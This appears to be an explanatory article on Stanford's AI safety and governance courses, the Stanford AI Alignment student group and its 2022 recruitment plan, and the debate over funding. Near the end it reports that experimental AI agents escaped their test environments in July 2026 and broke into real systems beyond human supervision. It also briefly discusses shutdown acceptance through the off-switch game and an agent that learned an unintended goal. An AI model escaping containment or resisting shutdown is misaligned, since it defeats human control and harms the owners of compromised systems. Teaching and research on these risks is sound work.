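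Two sessions on alignment followed. The first included coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This differs from ordinary preference learning because nobody can collect the choices people would make if they were better informed. An optional paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discusses how hard it is to measure preferences. The second was about replacing alignment with appropriateness, roughly the ability to judge what a particular setting calls for.

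Moore and Gottlieb also gave two sessions to the moral status of AI, a topic MS&E 338 leaves out. CS 186 students discuss whether switching off a robot could wrong it, while the off-switch game covers only whether the robot will let a person do so. Robert Long and colleagues argue that even a chance that AI systems can be wronged deserves attention now, since people may make very many of them. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao look to the features of living things for what matters morally, which would give less reason to worry about software.

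### Who makes the rules

CS 134 was new in winter 2025 and required no technical background. Its weekly sessions covered AI governance within organisations, within countries and between countries. Stanford scheduled Reuel for most of the sessions on evaluation and regulation, and Lamparth for those on jailbreaks, open models and the values built into AI systems. The fourth session was a case study of DeepSeek, held 11 days after the Chinese company released its R1 model and drew worldwide attention.

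Lamparth's session on values covered models that reflect Western norms too closely and how surveys from many countries might help correct this. CS 329H treats a similar problem as one of sampling and aggregation. CS 134 also covered which decisions need international coordination.

Students wrote either eight two-page papers or one long one, and those who did both received the higher of the two grades. The course may no longer be offered, since it is not in Stanford's computer science timetable for winter 2027, although the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative still lists it as a winter course under Lamparth.

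CS 283's instructors come from law, political science and computer science. They include Nate Persily, a law professor, and Rob Reich, a political theorist who spent 2024–25 as a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) begins with two opposed forecasts. *AI 2027* describes very rapid progress towards superhuman AI, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread gradually, as earlier inventions did. How urgently new rules are needed depends a good deal on which forecast is more accurate.

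The session on fairness included a result that resembles Arrow's theorem. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that several reasonable conditions for a fair risk score cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. A simple version uses two groups of 100 borrowers. In group A, 50 people will default on a loan, and in group B, 20 will. Suppose a bank's system flags 80% of the future defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group default. It must then wrongly flag 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers in group A, or 20%, but 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. The system is equally accurate for both groups by the first two measures, but reliable borrowers in group A are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. More data would not remove the conflict, so somebody has to decide which measure matters most.

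Students outside the law school write a philosophy paper, write a group policy memo, and design a way to test a model for a risk such as deception or persuasion. Each assignment counts for 30% of the grade, and attendance counts for the other 10%. Students may use AI tools if they disclose it, but anyone who submits even one fact or source invented by an AI fails the course.

### Shared staff and the Center for AI Safety

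Many of these courses share staff with CS 329H and CS 120. Koyejo was an instructor in both governance courses and was listed for a course on AI measurement in spring 2026. Reuel, a PhD student who does research in Koyejo's lab, taught in both governance courses and lectured in CS 120. Moore also lectured in CS 120, and Truong, Haupt and Koyejo thank him in the CS 329H textbook. Lamparth taught in CS 134, where students new to machine learning could watch his recorded introduction from CS 120.

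Shared staff may explain some of the overlap in topics. For instance, evaluation comes up in CS 120, CS 134 and CS 283, and Reuel taught the CS 134 session on it. The language-model courses share other staff, Yang and Hashimoto.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety keeps a list of recommended courses, which leaned towards robotics and control as of October 2026. Mac Schwager teaches at least three of the courses, on robot autonomy, feedback control and state estimation (working out a machine's position and motion from noisy sensors). Dorsa Sadigh teaches Safe and Interactive Robotics, and Grace Gao teaches navigation for autonomous systems. The list also includes Katz's validation course.

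This fits the research of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which names formal methods and "Learning & Control" among its five areas, along with transparency, governance and human–AI interaction. In robotics, engineers can often say in advance what counts as a failure, such as a collision, and then design and test the machine to avoid it. CS 329H deals with cases where nobody can specify the aim so precisely. The list also includes courses from outside engineering, such as CS 283 and AI's Psyche and Psych, taught by Nina Vasan.

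## What does the Stanford AI Alignment student group offer outside the classroom?

Students founded Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) in 2022 to bring more people from Stanford into AI safety careers. In its first year it ran reading groups and a seminar, and its founder also planned mentoring, working sessions and links to employers. Little is public about what it offers now.

### The split from Stanford Effective Altruism

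SAIA began inside Stanford Effective Altruism, the campus branch of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By early 2022 that group was holding more and more events on AI, including dinners with speakers, a reading group and a weekend on how to get a model to report what it has learned. Gabriel Mukobi, a student organiser, wrote on LessWrong that emails advertising an AI speaker drew many students the organisers had never met, including some who had heard of the group's introductory fellowship and decided not to apply. He also wrote that some existing members felt the group had no room left for other causes.

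In spring 2022 the organisers decided to split off a group for AI alone. Mukobi argued that people don't need to be effective altruists to work on alignment, and that the association with effective altruism puts off some students who would be good at the work.

Mukobi used "AI alignment" in the group's name for any work that directly reduces existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. This included governance and strategy as well as technical research. He avoided "AI safety" because the Stanford Center for AI Safety already used it, and he wanted to mark the new group's focus on long-term and catastrophic risks. SAIA was not meant to address problems such as a model misjudging loan applications, although those are alignment problems in the ordinary sense.

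### The 2022 plan

Mukobi drew the plan as a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil. Early in the quarter, before students' schedules filled up, organisers would reach them through university email lists, other student clubs and short announcements in lectures. An hour-long introductory session would include free food and books, a talk of about 20 minutes, a discussion, and a form for joining a reading group.

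The reading group was meant to teach students and to select them. Mukobi expected many to find they didn't want to work in the field, but he didn't want to lose promising students because they were bored or forgot the readings. Organisers would therefore send reminders and ask everyone to write a question in a shared spreadsheet before each meeting.

Students who finished, were still interested and seemed promising to the organisers would become core members, the trunk. Each would regularly meet one-to-one with an organiser or someone working in the field. At weekly coworking sessions, members would tell the group their goals and then work on them. Organisers would also recommend Stanford courses, form study groups around them and encourage members to publish research while still students. The branches were links to employers and researchers. Former members and other professionals would mentor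 members, give talks and pass on job openings.

Mukobi estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight (four hours), hold half-hour meetings with five core members (two and a half hours) and run one event (three and a half hours). At that rate, four organisers could support 64 reading-group members and 20 core members. Each organiser could support ten core members in the same hours by meeting them every two weeks instead, which the plan also allowed. The estimate leaves out preparation before the term, when Mukobi expected organisers to do most of the critical work.

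He also answered some likely objections, including that the field needs a few exceptional people more than it needs many good ones. Mukobi replied that broad outreach is a way to find the exceptional ones. If one student in 200 is exceptional, a group that reaches 100 students has about a 39% chance of including at least one, and a group that reaches 1,000 has a 99% chance. He acknowledged that his answer depended on those students not finding the field by themselves.

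Another objection was that some recruits would end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. Mukobi thought that recruiting would still be worthwhile even if half of them did, because far more people already work on capabilities. If there were 300 people in alignment and 30,000 in capabilities, one more person would add about 0.33% to the first group and 0.0033% to the second. This assumes that recruits to capabilities are no more influential than the people already there. It also assumes that the two kinds of work can be told apart, which is difficult with RLHF, an alignment method that also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

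In June 2023 Mukobi added a note that SAIA's first academic year had been "quite successful" but that the group had diverged significantly from some of these plans. The post is therefore best read as a record of his plans in 2022.

### AGI Safety Fundamentals and CS 329H

Most reading groups were to follow AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not trained for. Students better suited to policy work could follow a governance version.

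Richard Ngo compiled the alignment curriculum. An archived edition, probably from late 2022, has eight weeks of readings followed by a project. Each week, participants prepared for about two hours, then met in groups of four to six with a facilitator for 90 minutes. They needed some fluency in statistics and mathematical notation but no background in machine learning, and the curriculum did not aim to teach programming.

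One of the eight weeks covered learning from humans, the subject of all 18 CS 329H sessions, so participants spent about three and a half hours on it. They discussed it without exams or grades, whereas CS 329H students work through the derivations, take written and oral exams, and complete a research project.

A discussion question from the second week illustrates the difference. The researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Ngo asks whether "what the operator wants" means what they say, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection, and how the definition could apply to a group. A reading group might suggest following the majority, while a CS 329H student could show that majority preferences can form a cycle and calculate what a reward model would learn from them.

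The reading group covered a problem that a better reward model would not solve. Even if the reward is correct, an agent may learn a different goal that earned the same reward in training. This is called goal misgeneralization. In one of the assigned papers, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward for the coin was accurate, but in training the agent could earn it either by seeking the coin or by heading for the end of the level. CS 329H is mostly about estimating the reward well, and its 2026 schedule has no session on goal misgeneralization.

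Others have since revised the curriculum. BlueDot, a training organisation, produced a later edition, *AI Alignment (2023)*, and replaced it in 2024. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, has used a near copy of BlueDot's course that spends a full week on learning from human or AI feedback and the next on scalable oversight.

### What SAIA has run

SAIA's first seminar, in autumn 2022, was led by students but counted for course credit, according to a 2023 Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. SAIA had begun a second round of introductory and intermediate discussions by the following spring, and 100 students had completed the discussions when the article appeared. That is fairly close to the size Mukobi had planned, which with four organisers would have been 128 places over two terms.

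Much less is known about 2025 and 2026. Stanford AI Alignment's page on the Effective Altruism Forum gives its mission as speeding students into high-impact AI safety careers, building a community at Stanford and doing research. The page listed no upcoming events in June 2026, but the group may still have been active, since student groups often announce meetings by email, as SAIA did in its first year. No public syllabus or timetable shows what a student joining today would do. Some other groups publish more. MAIA's eight-week reading group in spring 2026, for example, had no work between meetings and covered RLHF as part of one unit.

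Stanford students can also join groups funded by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which bring together at least two disciplines and have a faculty mentor. Stanford HAI's *Student Affinity Groups* does not list SAIA for 2025–26, but it lists a group on global AI governance. That group's leaders included Anka Reuel and Andreas Haupt, and its themes included long-term risks. An earlier group, with Sanmi Koyejo as faculty sponsor, studied the welfare of people who label data for AI. It asked how to limit their exposure to distressing material and pay them fairly, which matters for any method that depends on human judgements.

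Students can also look for research experience outside Stanford. According to SPAR's *For Mentees*, the programme accepts students and graduates for research, engineering and governance projects in AI safety, and planned a separate round of applications for universities on the quarter system, such as Stanford.

### SERI and COLLEGE 107

Mukobi hoped to make SAIA part of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) or the Center for AI Safety, partly to benefit from their reputations. By 2023 SERI was sponsoring a student AI safety group, almost certainly SAIA. SERI also supported student research and held an annual conference. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had awarded more than $1.5 million to Paul Edwards and Steve Luby to launch SERI.

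Edwards has studied nuclear war and climate change, and Luby is an epidemiologist. In 2018 they began developing a first-year class on how to prevent human extinction. The class is now COLLEGE 107, Preventing Human Extinction, which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative lists as a four-unit spring course. Students study ways humanity could come close to extinction within the next hundred years, and the psychological, political and economic barriers to preventing this. They read academic work and apocalyptic fiction, take part in discussions, and complete written work.

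The class originally covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. It gives students deciding what to work on a broader starting point than SAIA does, because they have to weigh AI against other dangers. Edwards and Luby disagreed about AI in 2023. Luby had reordered the AI lessons to help students see the risk as imminent, while Edwards still considered climate change a bigger threat.

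### The argument over money and recruitment

The Washington Post article criticized how philanthropists were building up AI safety on campuses. Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work against rogue AI. Undergraduates who led a group could earn up to $80,000 a year through its university fellowship, which also put $14,500 towards their health insurance and covered up to $100,000 a year in group costs. Stanford HAI gave each of its student groups up to $1,000 for 2025–26. This difference could easily sway a student choosing between causes.

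Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said the movement had "hijacked" the conversation. She and other critics argued that it drew attention away from existing harms, such as biased mortgage algorithms and models trained on artists' work without payment. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that harms like algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that they and the larger risks both stem from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. He added that the foundation had chosen risks that others were neglecting because they seemed speculative, as it had with pandemics before COVID-19.

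Levine's point about neglect is a reasonable defence of the original decision to fund this work. The point about a common root is weaker, because a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them has usually done so on purpose. Making the model follow its developers' intentions more closely would not help the artists.

Edwards worried instead that much of the movement's writing appeared on online forums and bypassed expert review. "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out," he told the newspaper. The reading list partly supports this. The five core readings in the first week of Ngo's curriculum are essays, blog posts and a self-published report, though later weeks include research papers. SAIA's founder had also planned to avoid targeted outreach to AI professors who disagreed with the group, at least until it had a better reputation.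 Edwards welcomed a forthcoming alignment class that a new postdoctoral fellow would teach as "a regular Stanford class". This was probably Max Lamparth's course, which became CS 120.

Edwards also dismissed the idea that AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, saying too many humans would be "in the loop" for another 20 or 30 years. That looks less certain since July 2026, when more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into real systems. The agents came nowhere near taking over the world's computers, but human supervision did not contain them.

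Wang (2026) revived the funding criticism in *INVESTIGATION*, published in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. He argues that effective altruists used the July incident, an open letter from AI company employees, and a researcher's resignation to build support for slowing AI development. Much of his evidence is past jobs, donations, and shared funders. These ties show that the people involved belong to the same network, but people who share a worry would often have them without any coordinated plan.

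These programmes openly aimed to recruit people into AI safety careers. The organisers of an online course that used Ngo's curriculum wanted to motivate participants to work in the field, and their report, *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), records a rise from 5% to 37% in the share of participants working on AI safety. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because people who sign up for such a course are already interested and the field was growing.

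People also disagree about whether joining an AI company is a good way to make AI safer. Open Philanthropy hoped that the people it supported would join leading companies and push for change from inside. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told about 200 people at an HAI event in November that the companies say they support slowing down but don't act on it. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) also quotes his explanation that they do this to avoid a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, employees have at least some influence, though so far it has affected the companies' statements more than their pace of development.

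Coxon told students with technical skills that they had about a year to contribute at the leading companies before self-improving AI takes over the work. Mukobi's plan assumed that the field would still need people when new undergraduates graduated four years later. If Coxon's forecast is correct, a first-year student who joined a reading group now would graduate too late for technical research, and the governance readings would be more useful.
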